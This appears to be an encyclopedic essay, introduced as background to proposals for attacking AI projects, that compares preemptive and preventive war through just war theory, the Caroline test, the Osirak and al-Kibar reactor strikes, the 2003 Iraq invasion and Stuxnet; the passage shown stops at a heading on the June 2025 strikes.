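# Preemptive and preventive war, and the precedents cited for attacking AI projects

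## The difference between preemptive and preventive war

A state wages preemptive war to forestall an attack that another state is about to launch. It wages preventive war to stop a more distant danger, such as a rival growing stronger, when no attack is under way or imminent. Just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when and how states may fight, has usually allowed preemptive war and condemned preventive war. Since 2023 some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed or predicted attacks to stop projects from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Would such attacks be preemptive or preventive war, and could they be just?

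Governments tend to blur the two terms because preemption is more respectable. Douglas Lovelace, introducing a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, complains that officials and analysts have confused preemption, "which is not controversial", with prevention, "which is". Scholars also differ over how much prevention covers. Dipert (2021) defines a preventive war as an attack on a nation that the attacker reasonably believes will attack at some indefinite or non-immediate time. An older, broader usage also includes wars against a neighbour's growing power, whether or not anyone can identify an attack the neighbour intends to make.

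### Just cause and the UN Charter

Three of just war theory's conditions for going to war matter most for first strikes. A state must have a just cause, and the standard example is defence against aggression. War must be a last resort, meaning that no less harmful measure offers a reasonable hope of success. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the fighting must not do more harm than the evil it removes. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* (2026) sets out the Catholic version of these rules, under which the damage an aggressor inflicts must be "lasting, grave, and certain". The requirement of certainty makes preventive war hard to defend, and the primer concludes that speculative future threats and general hostility do not justify force.

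The last-resort condition is at least as hard to satisfy. The philosopher Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, points out that if the feared aggression lies in the indefinite future, there is always something else to try first, such as negotiation, new alliances or stronger deterrence. He also worries about proportionality, because the danger lies in the intentions of the other side's rulers. An effective preventive war will probably have to remove them, and wars for unconditional surrender are long and bloody. The proportionality worry applies less to a raid on a single installation, which leaves the rulers in place and free to rebuild.

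Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Lawyers disagree about whether this allows a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that many read the words literally and conclude that it does not. Preemption is therefore more controversial among lawyers than Lovelace's remark suggests. Nobody in the debate McMahan describes thinks preventive war is legal.

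Lawyers who take the more permissive view rely on the word "inherent" in Article 51. They hold that the article preserved the right of self-defence that states had by custom before 1945, and that this right included anticipatory self-defence, the use of force before an armed attack has occurred. They usually look to the Caroline affair, a dispute over a steamboat, for the limits of that right.

### The Caroline test

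In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, armed men, many of them American, seized Navy Island on the Canadian side of the Niagara River and used it as a base for attacks on the mainland. An American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried men and arms to them from the New York shore. The local British commander, Colonel McNab, decided to destroy the ship at the island, but by nightfall on 29 December it had returned to its American dock. He sent his men across the river anyway. They set the ship on fire and cast it loose, and the current carried it over Niagara Falls. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, thinks the raid probably killed one American, while Timothy Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, says it killed two.

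Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in an 1841 letter that Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defense" that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He repeated this passage in 1842 to the British envoy Lord Ashburton. This standard, known as the Caroline test, has several separate requirements.

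The necessity must be instant, so a danger a year or two away does not count. It must also be overwhelming. Webster did not say how grave the danger must be, and Kearley warns that a strict reading would be absurd, because a state could not defend an empty stretch of its own border unless the attack threatened the nation's survival. "No choice of means" rules out force wherever a peaceful remedy would work, such as a protest to the neighbouring government or, today, an appeal to the Security Council. "No moment for deliberation" rules it out wherever there is time to think. Webster also required that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive", because the necessity that justifies an act also limits it. Modern lawyers, like the moral theorists, call this limit proportionality, but they use the word more narrowly, to mean that a state may use only as much force as it takes to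 stop the attack.

McNab's own raid fits the test badly, because he had time to watch the ship, make a plan and change it. Webster and Ashburton agreed on the rule but still disagreed about the facts.

The incident is also an odd source for a rule about striking first, because the rebels had occupied Canadian soil and shelled the mainland weeks before the raid. The British were responding to an attack that had already begun. Waxman credits this point to the law professor Craig Forcese and admits that his own earlier work got it wrong. According to Kearley, Webster was concerned only with force used on the territory of a neighbour at peace, and commentators turned his sentence into a general rule of self-defence only after 1945. States can still accept the rule today, but its authority comes from later agreement and very little from the incident itself.

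### Walzer's argument against preventive war

The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern account of the moral distinction in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thinks Webster's rule is too strict to be useful, because it permits only something like a reflex, "a throwing up of one's arms at the very last minute", which nobody needs a theory to justify. Governments on the edge of war often have days or weeks to agonise over whether to strike, and outsiders tend to sympathise with a likely victim well before the final moment. Walzer therefore imagines a spectrum of anticipation, with Webster's reflex at one end and preventive war, which a government chooses freely in response to a distant danger, at the other. He starts from the preventive end and looks for where to draw a line.

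The classic case for preventive war came from the balance of power, the idea that no European state should grow strong enough to dominate the rest. Francis Bacon had urged rulers to "keep due sentinel" over their neighbours, in case any of them should "overgrow" through new territory or trade. Walzer reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that the balance preserves the liberties of Europe, and so is worth defending even at some loss. The second is that fighting early, before the balance tips, greatly reduces the losses, because a state that waits will have to fight a larger war at worse odds or else give up its liberty. The now-or-never argument is a sharper version of this claim about timing. It holds that a state may attack a distant threat today because a limited attack later will fail or kill far more people.

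Walzer replies to this on utilitarian grounds too. Power shifts all the time, and if every shift were a reason to fight, states would forever be fighting what Edmund Burke in 1760 called "innumerable and fruitless wars". Walzer argues that it would be better to wait until a strong neighbour misuses its strength. Lee explains how preventive wars would lead to more wars. After each preventive war, the next attacker's reputation suffers less, because someone else has already broken the norm. Each one also gives outright aggressors a pretext and weakens deterrence, which works only if a state that holds back can expect to be left alone. Where first strikes are common, both sides have reason to fear a surprise attack and to attack first.

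These mechanisms are plausible, but Walzer does not rest his case on them. Nobody can count the wars that a prohibition has prevented, and he says the utilitarian calculation would require knowing how the wars left unfought would have gone. His own argument begins from what it means to be threatened. Even reasonable fear does not mean that a state is under threat, because somebody must be threatening it, and the threat must show in what the other side does.

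Walzer tests this on the War of the Spanish Succession, which eighteenth-century writers regarded as the model preventive war. Louis XIV of France had a long record of expansion. In 1700 his grandson, the Duke of Anjou, was offered the Spanish throne, and Louis refused to exclude him from the French succession, so one man might someday rule both countries. Britain led an alliance to war. Half a century later, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel drew on the case to argue that a state that has shown "injustice, rapacity, pride, ambition" becomes a suspicious neighbour. If it is about to gain a great increase in power, others may demand guarantees, and if it resists giving them, they may use force. But Vattel conceded that, in hindsight, the allies had been "too suspicious". Walzer thinks the whole approach was wrong. He argues that the Spanish had invited Anjou for their own reasons, and that Britain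 should have responded by forming closer ties with Austria and waiting to see what Louis did.

Walzer's deepest objection concerns the people a preventive war kills. Soldiers massed for an attack are already serving an aggressive purpose, but soldiers in a country that might or might not become dangerous are not. "It will always be a charge against us", he writes, that we made war on people whose activities were legitimate and threatened no one. Calculations about the balance of power do not rebut this charge, because they leave those people out.

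### Sufficient threat and the Six-Day War

Walzer rejects both ends of the spectrum and draws the line at what he calls sufficient threat. Boasts and insults don't meet that standard, and neither do the military preparations typical of an arms race, unless they violate "some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". Under this rule, a rival's faster progress in any technological race would not justify war, but its breach of an agreed cap might.

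Walzer's standard of sufficient threat has three parts, each stricter than its counterpart in Vattel. First, a state must show a manifest intent to injure through current and particular signs, whereas Vattel accepted a record of past ambition. Second, it must be actively preparing in a way that makes the intent a positive danger; Vattel required only a growth in power. Third, waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly magnify the risk. For this Walzer requires present dangers that are getting worse, while Vattel asked only whether the neighbour refused guarantees about the future. This last condition closely resembles the old premise that fighting early means smaller losses, and on its own it would permit preventive war. Because Walzer also requires intent and preparation, an argument for attack that relies on timing alone does not meet his standard.

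His test case is June 1967. In mid-May, after false Soviet reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border, Egypt put its forces on maximum alert and began moving them into the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the United Nations force stationed there. On 22 May President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had long said it would treat as a cause of war. On 29 May he announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Jordan placed its army under Egyptian command the next day, and Iraq joined the alliance a few days later. Israel attacked on 5 June.

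Walzer calls Israel's strike on Egypt "a clear case of legitimate anticipation", though he thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war. Nasser would have been delighted to close the straits and keep his army on the border without a fight. But Egypt's large regular army could stay in the Sinai indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay mobilized for long. Accepting the situation would have left Israel open to attack at any time. Western governments would not press Egypt to back down, and each day of diplomacy seemed only to isolate Israel further. Walzer draws from this the general rule that states may use force against threats of war when failing to do so "would seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence". He admits that the word "seriously" leaves a lot to judgement.

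If Egypt did not intend to attack, Israel was not forestalling an imminent one, and the war that Walzer treats as the model of justified preemption falls somewhat outside the strict definition of the term. Lee takes a tighter standard from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, under which a first strike is justified once the opponent has committed itself to attack in an "ostensibly irrevocable way". If Walzer is right about Nasser's intentions, Israel's strike could meet that standard only because Egypt seemed committed to attacking at the time. Appearances are a poor guide in a crisis because, as an essay published by the Carnegie Council observes, a government can rarely be sure whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or a precaution taken out of fear.

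### Can preventive war be just in principle?

McMahan accepts most of Walzer's practical conclusion but disputes the reasoning behind it. He argues that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend against harm already suffered. Imminence matters as evidence that the harm is very likely. But a distant attack can be more certain than an imminent one, because a man already swinging his fist may still repent, miss, or be stopped by sudden pain.

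McMahan illustrates this with a hypothetical case. You have an illness that will leave you fully paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you then, and you find the detailed plan in his diary. The police believe him and think you are deluded. Only one hospital can keep you alive, so you cannot flee, and no other protection is available. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, though the attack is not imminent. By analogy, many people would accept a preventive war if there is compelling evidence that an unjust attack will come, if the chance to remove the threat will later be gone or involve far greater losses, and if peaceful means have failed. The second condition repeats the now-or-never argument, but here it is combined with a demand for evidence.

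Walzer's question about who dies is the real difficulty for this view, and McMahan addresses it with an example. He imagines a five-year-old whose genes give him a better than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Perhaps society may confine the boy for life, but it would wrong him by doing so and owe him compensation, because he has done nothing to make himself liable to confinement, meaning that he has not lost his right against it. If the targets of preventive war are like this boy, the war kills innocent people, and only an overwhelming necessity could excuse it.

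Unlike the boy, a state may already have committed an offence that both raises the danger of a later attack and is evidence of one. McMahan suggests that Egypt's closing of the straits was such an offence. It was too small to justify a war by itself, but together with the threat it pointed to, it was enough to make Egypt liable. Or a state may already be working on a plan of attack, like the enemy with the diary. McMahan even says that a bare intention could make a person liable if others could be sure of it. Others can hardly ever be sure of a government's intentions, because a state's conduct depends on many people with conflicting aims. He suggests that anyone who trusts such forecasts check how many of those in last year's newspapers came true.

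Even when the forecast is right, a preventive attack mostly hits the wrong people. The planners are seldom feasible targets. The soldiers attacked instead may never have heard of the plan, and some would have left the army before it was carried out. McMahan finds it plausible that volunteers, by enlisting, took on a share of responsibility for whatever their government later did, since their enlisting adds substantially to the threat once it plans an unjust attack. But conscripts who know nothing of the plan bear very little responsibility, he thinks, and it is hard to see how soldiers who would have left by then bear any. He concludes, much as Walzer does, that preventive war can be just in principle but that the burden of justification "can rarely be met".

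The disagreement matters most for attacks that do not need to kill soldiers. Walzer objects that preventive war kills people who threaten no one. That objection is much weaker when the target is a machine in an empty building, and McMahan's best candidate for a just preventive attack is a raid on an installation, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The attacker still needs equally strong evidence and must still have tried other means.

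In a 2006 preface to his book, Walzer still rejected preventive war, but he allowed what he called "preventive force", meaning coercion short of war, against a brutal regime that has been aggressive or murderous before and may be so again. He had in mind the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991. An embargo or a no-fly zone is legally an act of war, but Walzer treated such measures differently because he thought they came without war's "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences". His exception therefore depends on predicting that limited force will stay limited, and it covers regimes with a violent record, which a rival developing a new technology may not have.

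Soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Marcia Kupfer (2026), in *On War*, asked Walzer about a blogger's argument that Israel faces enemies permanently committed to its destruction and that diplomacy with them wastes time. Walzer again defended Israel's 1967 strike, though he now spoke of the "immediate threat" from Egyptian troops in the Sinai, a firmer description than in his book. He still found preventive war "much harder to justify", because a distant threat leaves time for deterrence, diplomacy and alliances. He said that he was no absolutist and could not rule out every exception to the rules of war, but that military history is full of crimes that somebody called necessary. He advised people to start worrying as soon as they heard themselves arguing from necessity.

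Walzer's example was the Cold War. More than once, people in the West called for a strike on the Soviet Union before it could strike them. Western governments instead rebuilt Europe with the Marshall Plan, formed NATO and kept talking to Moscow. "It was smart to wait it out," he told Kupfer. One rivalry that ended well cannot prove that waiting is always safe, and Walzer was judging it after he knew the outcome. But the Cold War does count against the blogger's premise that an enemy's ideology fixes its conduct for good. Walzer said that if communism ever did inspire an eternal war on the capitalist West, "the inspiration had a beginning and an end".

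## Attacking a reactor before it runs: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Waiting makes sense only if a state can still act later. The now-or-never argument covers cases where it supposedly cannot, and the usual example is a nuclear reactor under construction. Before a reactor is fuelled, bombers can destroy it without harming people beyond the site. Once it has run for a while, its core holds intensely radioactive material that bombs might scatter over the surrounding country. Israel has twice destroyed an unfinished reactor, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

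### The raid on Osirak

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor, usually called Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

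Before bombing the reactor, Israel pressed France and the United States to stop the project, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions that damaged the reactor cores at a French plant before delivery. According to Israel Hayom's *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid* (2021), Israeli planners thought bombing would delay Iraq by several months or, at most, several years. The head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Sagi, opposed the strike because he doubted that the gain justified the operational risk and the foreign reaction.

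On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. In its *Letter dated 8 June 1981* to the Security Council, the Government of Israel said it had expected the reactor to start up in July or September. It argued that a raid after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of people. It had chosen a Sunday so that the foreign staff would be away, and it announced that none of them was hurt, but Reiter reports that a French technician died.

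The UN Security Council's record of its 12 June meeting shows that Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the raid under the inherent right of self-defence in Article 51. He quoted the jurist Humphrey Waldock, who had called it "a travesty" to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. Blum stressed that Osirak had been weeks from starting up. Startup would have ended Israel's chance to bomb the reactor safely, but Blum himself did not expect Iraq to have a weapons capability until the mid-1980s, and even then an attack would not necessarily have been imminent. The raid therefore fails the Caroline test, which requires the necessity of self-defence to be instant, and it was preventive by the ordinary definition.

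On 19 June all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487 (1981). They condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, declared that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but they did not impose sanctions. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had proposed condemning Israel harshly while drawing "the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Ireland's delegate told the Council he found it deeply worrying that Israel claimed a right to do the same again.

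### The now-or-never argument, premise by premise

Walzer set out the case for the raid in *No Strikes*, a 2002 essay in The New Republic. He presented it as an argument that people sometimes make and said what would follow if it applied to Israel, but he did not quite endorse it. Its first premise is that the Iraqi threat was not imminent. The usual rule would then forbid the raid, so the case depends on other premises to show why Israel could not use the time it had.

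Israel argued that an attack on the working reactor would have endangered civilians for many miles around. Its conduct was consistent with a sincere belief in this. Blum told the Council that Israeli pilots had spared two smaller Iraqi reactors because they were already running. But Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the bombed site in December 1982, rejected the claim about fallout over Baghdad. American-led forces bombed the two smaller reactors in the 1991 Gulf War, which provided a partial test. Archie Hamilton, a British minister, told Parliament that significant contamination beyond the immediate area was "very unlikely" (Hansard, 1991). Osirak was a bigger reactor, so this does not settle what a later raid on it would have done, but it makes Israel's forecast of tens of thousands of victims harder to accept.

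The argument also assumes that a single raid could stop Iraq in 1981, but that later only a full-scale war could. Its moral case rests mostly on this comparison. If Israel would otherwise soon have had to choose between a much bloodier war and an Iraqi bomb, the raid spared lives on both sides.

Finally, Iraq was already formally at war with Israel, and Walzer called its hostility "visible, threatening, and immediate". He relied on this to deny that the United States could use the same argument in 2002. But if the two countries really were at war, the raid did not start one, and Israel did not need a theory of preventive war to justify it. The members of the Security Council did not view the raid as part of an existing war. The state of war is better understood as evidence of Saddam's intentions.

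Walzer also drew a lesson from Osirak that favours restraint. After 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq supervised the destruction of materials that would have been dangerous to bomb. Inspection can therefore still work against a reactor that has started up, when bombing no longer can, if the government lets inspectors in or other states are willing to force it to.

Under Walzer's own standard of sufficient threat, Iraq's intent to injure was manifest. Waiting would also have greatly magnified the risk if Israel was right about the fallout and about what the reactor would produce, as most of its leaders believed. It is doubtful whether Iraq met the condition of active preparation. It was acquiring a research reactor under inspection, and whether that turned its hostility into a positive danger depends on what the reactor could do and how far the programme had advanced.

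### Did the strike work?

Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken seven or eight months to make at the Israeli rate and five years at the CIA's.

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. By Reiter's account, diverting one bomb's worth of plutonium would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, while French technicians were there every day. The diversion would have used up extra fuel, which France supplied and could withhold. Critics of the inspections, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, thought Iraq could evade them. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French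 technicians stayed on site throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. The American documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) support his view, since they suggest that the Europeans building Osirak had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

After the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq would now build a bomb in secret to deter Israel. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* mentions only a tenfold increase in people and money. The programme seems certain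 to have grown a great deal, though exactly how much is unclear.

Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she describes how badly the new programme went at first. Its scientists promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990, knew by 1987 that they would miss the date, and blamed another agency. Even so, she thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

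Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, who Reiter thinks makes the best case for the raid, credits this to the loss of the reactor, which left Iraq with enrichment problems it could not overcome. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes Osirak would have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. In any case, by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several design problems common to plutonium and uranium bombs, such as how to make the explosive lenses that compress the core.

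Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, so its lack of one is little evidence that the raid worked. It is harder to know what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked. He might have started a secret programme anyway once he found that inspectors made Osirak useless for weapons. Reiter grants this but thinks it would have happened later. On this evidence, the strike gained Israel little and left it facing a larger programme hidden from inspectors. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped that programme, but the war came about because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody in 1981 could have counted on.

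### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the target's response. Suppose that if a state waits, there is a 30 percent risk that its rival will get a bomb. If the state strikes and the rival gives up, the risk falls to 10 percent. If the rival rebuilds in secret, it rises to 40 percent. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gives up. The risk after a strike is then

10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 30*p* percent.

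This is lower than 30 percent only if *p* is greater than one third. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of giving up, the strike cuts the risk to 25 percent. Even when every bomb hits its target, the strike raises the risk to 34 percent if that chance is only 20 percent.

The result also depends on what the state would do instead of striking. If better inspections would cut the risk of waiting from 30 to 20 percent, the strike helps only if the chance that the target gives up is greater than two thirds. The last-resort condition is therefore practical as well as moral, because each good alternative raises the standard that a strike must meet. The example leaves out the people the strike kills, the chance of a wider war, and the value of delay, which can be considerable if a government has a plan for using the time.

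### Syria in 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials said in 2008 that it had housed a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and well suited to making plutonium. It was a gas-cooled graphite reactor, broadly the kind that France had refused to sell Iraq. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA, and the site had neither the inspectors nor the French technicians who could have noticed a diversion at Osirak. The evidence of active preparation was thus stronger than in Iraq.

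The American government still declined to attack. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President George W. Bush recalls that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack on a sovereign state on that basis and proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert, who had the same intelligence about the building, ordered the strike.

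Syria cleared away the ruins, put up a new building and maintained that the old one had been an ordinary military site. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

Israel did not officially admit the raid until March 2018. It had kept quiet partly to avoid humiliating President Bashar al-Assad, which might have pushed him to retaliate. Assad also had reason to say little, because a loud complaint would have drawn attention to what Syria had been building. Few governments protested, and the Security Council passed no resolution like the one of 1981. But the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could look at it.

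The quiet after the 2007 raid is weak evidence that states had come to accept such strikes as lawful. Custom becomes international law when states act in a certain way and also treat the conduct as lawful, and in 2007 Israel offered no legal claim for other states to accept or reject. It did make such a claim in 1981, and the Security Council rejected it unanimously. The 2007 raid is a stronger political precedent, because it showed that a government can destroy a secret reactor with almost no diplomatic consequences if both sides prefer silence. It also bore out Ireland's worry in 1981 that Israel would repeat the Osirak raid.

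Syria never rebuilt the reactor. In a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that states in the early stages of nuclear research may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and have trouble finding suppliers. That fits Syria, which had relied on North Korea. The civil war that began in 2011 made rebuilding harder still, but it doesn't explain why Syria hadn't rebuilt in the previous four years. The early stage of Syria's program can't be the whole explanation either, since Iraq was not far along in 1981. But Iraq had oil money, trained physicists and a ruler whom the raid had made more determined. An attacker has to judge these conditions in advance, and Israel's planners in 1981 spent far more effort on the reactor than on how Saddam would respond.

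## Acting on uncertain evidence: Iraq in 2003, Stuxnet and Iran

Israel knew that the sites it bombed in 1981 and 2007 were reactors. By contrast, the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely because of suspected chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that Iraq had in fact given up years before.

### The Bush doctrine and the invasion of Iraq

President Bush argued in a speech at West Point in June 2002, and in that September's National Security Strategy, that the United States could not wait for threats to develop fully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists and hostile states, he said, might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. The strategy called for a new understanding of imminence. Under this policy, which the administration called preemption, the United States might act even if it did not know when or where an enemy would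 strike.

Walzer objected in The New Republic that this was the wrong word. Nobody expected Iraq to attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday", so there was nothing to preempt. He granted that modern weapons had perhaps narrowed the gap between preemption and prevention, but he thought the administration was not acting as if the threat were as urgent as it claimed. If it believed Iraq was about to get a nuclear bomb, spending months threatening war instead of fighting looked like "criminal negligence". He argued that an administration with time to make threats also had time to send back the UN inspectors, who had left Iraq in 1998.

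Walzer's alternative was inspections backed by force. He compared Iraq to a convict on parole. The 1991 peace terms had taken away part of its sovereignty because it had been an aggressor, so he thought a war to enforce the inspections would have been just. He wanted Europe and the United States to give Saddam a deadline they were prepared to enforce, and he expected Saddam to suspend his weapons work for as long as their commitment lasted. The plan's weakness was that it depended on this commitment, which had already lapsed once, in the 1990s. Walzer admitted that if inspectors could not get in or could not work, many people would "very reluctantly" support the war.

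The inspectors returned in November 2002, as American troops gathered in the Gulf. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, asked for a few more months. The invasion began on 20 March. In its formal legal case, the US government claimed that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, as Just Security notes, and did not rely on the Bush doctrine.

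After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found some old chemical shells, and evidence that Saddam hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had learned after the 1991 war that the secret nuclear programme Iraq had built since the Osirak raid was larger than they had thought, and from then on they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

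### Dipert's threshold

Despite the failure in Iraq, Dipert (2006) argues in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* that some governments can know enough to fight a preventive war, and that better intelligence will make such cases more common. One of his examples resembles McMahan's enemy with the diary, except that the victim does not know which day the attack will come. Dipert thinks the victim may still strike first if the evidence is strong enough.

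Like McMahan, Dipert treats imminence as a matter of evidence. People who wait usually learn more and correct their mistakes, so the earlier a state attacks, the more likely it is to be acting on an error. But governments can now learn more from satellites, sensors and intercepted messages. Dipert suggests that a modern state may have better evidence of a future attack than an older state, relying on a hand-carried letter, had of an attack that had already happened. If the older state could justly go to war on its evidence, he sees no reason why the modern one could not.

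Dipert summarises his view in a rough formula,

*J* ∝ *P* × *H* × *W*,

where *J* is how justified the war is, *P* the probability of the enemy's attack, *H* the harm it would do and *W* the danger of waiting. Each factor must also pass a minimum of its own, so a state cannot justify a war by multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny probability. The evidence of hostile intent and of dangerous weapons must be "all but certain", and the state needs good reason to think that its sources have been right before.

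To estimate the threshold, Dipert simulated a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack each other. Some players used tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move. Others had some warning of the opponent's next move and often attacked first, though sometimes by mistake. These preventive players often did better than tit-for-tat, and with some settings total destruction was lower. When mistaken attacks rose much above 10 percent, total destruction increased. Dipert infers that a state should be about 90 percent accurate, but warns that the result depends heavily on the payoffs he chose.

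How strict that standard is depends on what the 10 percent measures. Suppose a state has 100 hostile rivals over the years, only 5 of which would ever attack. Its intelligence agencies identify all 5, but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the other 95, or 9 to 10 states. If the state attacks every rival they flag, about two thirds of its preventive wars will be against countries that would never have attacked. To keep mistaken wars to one in ten, the agencies could wrongly flag only about one harmless rival in 170.

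Dipert applied his criteria to Iraq. He thinks it was rational, though mistaken, to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, but he doubts that such weapons were a grave enough threat to justify war. The evidence for biological and nuclear weapons "almost certainly" fell short. His threshold would therefore have ruled out a war over Iraq's weapons, which counts in its favour. But the case also gives reason to doubt his optimism about technology. The United States had the best surveillance in the world and had watched Iraq for twelve years, yet it was wrong about whether the weapons existed, which is easier to determine than whether Saddam would use them.

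Dipert also proposes an outside check. If a government cannot persuade like-minded countries with their own intelligence, its evidence is probably too weak. But he thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to pass this check in 2003, despite opposition from France, Germany and Russia. So a false belief would have passed the check. Allies share intelligence, and when several governments rely on the same bad source, their agreement adds little evidence.

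### Stuxnet

A government that is unsure of its evidence might prefer sabotage, because a mistake would kill fewer people. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. Stuxnet altered their speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility, but David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that they had built it together, partly so that Israel would not bomb the plant.

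The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the operation had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered and kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Stuxnet did little lasting damage and may have led Iran to run its plants better. These estimates are hard to choose between because early centrifuges often broke anyway and nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack.

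As far as anyone knows, Stuxnet killed nobody, so Walzer's objection about the people a preventive war kills hardly applies. The legal objection is harder to avoid. In the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, a group of lawyers agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment. Under the UN Charter, launching it therefore needed the same kind of legal justification as bombing Natanz would have.

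The lawyers disagreed over whether Stuxnet was also an "armed attack", the condition that Article 51 sets for using force in self-defence. In 1986 the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, and only some of the lawyers thought the damage at Natanz was grave enough. The American government holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. On that view, if Stuxnet was illegal, Iran could have answered with proportionate force. But Iran played down the damage and never claimed such a right, much as Syria kept quiet about its reactor.

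Sabotage can still spread and provoke revenge. Stuxnet escaped from Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers. In 2012 another program wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. Yet Stuxnet did not start a war. Any delay it caused came before the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted close inspection and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

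### The strikes of June 2025

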